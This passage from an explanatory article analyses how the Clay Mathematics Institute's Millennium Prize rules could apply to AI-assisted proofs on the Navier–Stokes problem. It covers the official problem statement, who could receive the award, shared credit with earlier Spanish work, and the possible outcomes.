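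But this clause does not apply to Navier–Stokes. It belongs to Section 5(c), which covers only "the other Problems". For example, the institute could use the small award for a counterexample to the Hodge conjecture. Under Section 5(b), a resolution of Navier–Stokes or P versus NP "in either direction" goes through the standard evaluation.

The small award isn't available here, because the list in Section 8 refers back to Section 5(c). Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), a report from the agency Europa Press, nevertheless lists the small award among the institute's possible decisions. It also says the award is for a counterexample that leads to the problem's "resolution", where the English text has "reformulation".

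The institute doesn't say why it treats the two problems differently from the others. Presumably it does so because their official descriptions accept either answer. Most of the others ask for a proof of a particular conjecture, and a counterexample might only expose a minor flaw in how the conjecture was stated. If that was the reason, the institute didn't foresee that a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations might also depend on a detail of the wording.

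Two other clauses help OpenAI. Section 5(a) requires a complete solution to the problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description", and Section 5(d) excludes papers that address only closely related scientific questions. Under both, the standard is Fefferman's text, which includes statement C, rather than what most specialists wanted to know.

The institute could still refuse a prize because of the force. It has sole discretion over whether an answer is satisfactory, and it may interpret or change its rules. But it would be using that general discretion to go against the more specific clauses. A refusal would also be harder to justify now than in September, since the unforced proof has shown that the equations break down with or without the force.

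### What the institute and its president have said

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not commented on the force. In its statement of 11 September, it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it did not mention OpenAI or statement C. It described the problem as being about the existence and smoothness of solutions in three-dimensional space, which fits both the forced and unforced versions.

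The Clay Mathematics Institute's 4 December statement was mostly about the Riemann hypothesis. It referred to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been settled, but didn't mention the unforced proof and again left out the force. The change from "apparently been settled" to "claims" may mean very little, although it sounds more guarded. The rules bar the institute from responding to requests to recognise a solution's status, so it is likely to avoid taking sides at this stage.

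The December statement is more informative about AI. The institute acknowledged that its rules date from when computers and formal proof checking were much less developed, but maintained that the principles behind them are still valid and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding." By that standard, a Lean check is not enough, and OpenAI's proof also needs people who can explain it. Lei and Ren's exposition could therefore help it qualify for the prize.

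The institute's president, Martin Bridson, promised AFP in September that the evaluation would be "absolutely rigorous". In early December the BBC asked him whether Alpöge could receive the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes him as replying, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." He added that conversations were ongoing and said, "We haven't decided."

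His answer was about Riemann, but the question is harder to answer for OpenAI's proof. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model for about six weeks and supplied the initial strategy, according to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary from Estonia's public broadcaster. OpenAI's staff managed their agents but say they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics.

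### Does anyone have to claim the prize?

"We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result," OpenAI wrote on 8 September. But there is no procedure for claiming the prize, and the institute accepts no direct submissions. It follows the mathematical literature itself, assuming that a plausible solution will be "effectively unmissable", so it could evaluate OpenAI's proof and offer a prize without hearing from the company.

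OpenAI could still hold up the process by never sending its paper to a journal. Someone else's article might then qualify under a literal reading, because the rules don't specify who has to publish the solution. That article would have to contain a complete proof, so Lei and Ren's exposition would have to add at least the argument that no other smooth solution exists.

Not claiming a prize is also different from refusing one. Perelman refused his, and according to ERR Novaator, one reason was that he disliked the institute's decision not to honour Richard Hamilton too, whose work he considered important to his own success. OpenAI's sentence doesn't cover what the company would do if the institute offered it the prize. The money would hardly influence the decision, since the computing alone cost several million dollars. According to the AFP report, Bubeck said this was roughly 1,000 times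 what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results.

The harder question is whom the institute would offer the prize to. Under Section 8(d), any "person" may be eligible, apart from the institute's serving board members and scientific advisers and anyone whom US tax law disqualifies because of close ties to the foundation. The rules contain nothing about AI. A model is not a legal person, so it presumably could not receive the money. A company might, because legal texts often use "person" for companies too. But Section 8(a) provides for dividing a prize among solvers "or their heirs", which suggests that the institute had human beings in mind. The institute could also choose members of OpenAI's staff, but by their own account they contributed little of the mathematics, so it would be odd to call them the solvers.

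### The claim of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Under Section 8(b), the institute will pay "special attention" to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution". It may mention the earlier work in the prize citation, recommend including its author in the award, or do both.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa clearly published first, but whether OpenAI's proof depends crucially on their work is debatable. They think it does. In RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), Córdoba said everything had been solved with their ideas and methods. RTVE also reports that OpenAI acknowledged their contribution after first leaving it out. In an interview with the news agency EFE, published in ABC Color's *Matemáticos españoles celebran reconocimiento OpenAI para resolver 'problema del milenio'* (2026), both insisted that no AI could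 have solved the problem without earlier work by them and other mathematicians, but said that people would have needed much longer without AI.

On the other side, OpenAI's collapsing vortex is a different mechanism from their layers, and nobody has shown that the agents used their papers. If "depends" means that the proof would fail without their theorems, their case is weak. But the clause refers to "insights", a broader term that could cover their strategy of designing the force. Quanta Magazine wrote that the intellectual debt to them seemed clear. Mentioning them in the citation would be easy to justify, and giving them a share of the money would be defensible.

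The clause gives Alpöge and Buckmaster much less. OpenAI's agents finished before the pair posted their forced Euler proof, so the agents could not have relied on the published version, though they may have learned from other sources.

The clause probably doesn't allow Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to receive the prize in place of an AI. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined this happening because the institute can't give the prize to an AI. But the clause only allows the institute to include the author of earlier work in an award, which implies that someone else is receiving it for the solution. The two mathematicians' own theorems don't prove C, because their forces weren't smooth enough. Both told EFE they hadn't considered claiming any reward.

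### Possible outcomes with two proofs

Each problem has a single million-dollar prize, and no clause reserves it for whoever solved the problem first. The institute has therefore had two possible solutions to consider since 20 November.

| Outcome | Text of the rules | Inference about what it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Award for OpenAI's proof of C | A resolution in either direction gets the standard evaluation | Publication, and a recipient the institute accepts as the solver |
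| Award for the unforced proof | The same | Publication with the missing numerical data, and an initial velocity that meets the official conditions |
| Shared award | The institute may divide a prize among "multiple solvers" or include authors of earlier work | Both proofs count as solutions, or OpenAI's depends crucially on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work |
| No award | The institute may withhold a prize if it can't decide on correctness, attribution or whether an award is appropriate | No qualifying publication, or a dispute over credit that the institute can't resolve |

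The text of the rules favours an award for C, because OpenAI's theorem matches an official statement and came first. In practice, the institute might find it easier to reward the unforced proof, which has two named human authors and would not require a decision about the force. That proof could also satisfy the official wording if its initial velocity qualifies. However, Alpöge and Buckmaster also relied heavily on AI, so the institute would still have to decide how to treat AI's role. An award to them would also pass over a solution that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

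Splitting the prize between the two groups would avoid that, if OpenAI or its staff were willing to accept. Splitting it between OpenAI and the two Spanish mathematicians would have a different basis, because the institute would be recognising earlier insights as well as a solution.

If the institute decides against any award, it may reconsider only if new information emerges, and only after another two years. It does not explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it evaluates, and its records stay closed for fifty years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them. If it rejected OpenAI's proof because of the force, mathematicians might not learn the reason until at least 2078.
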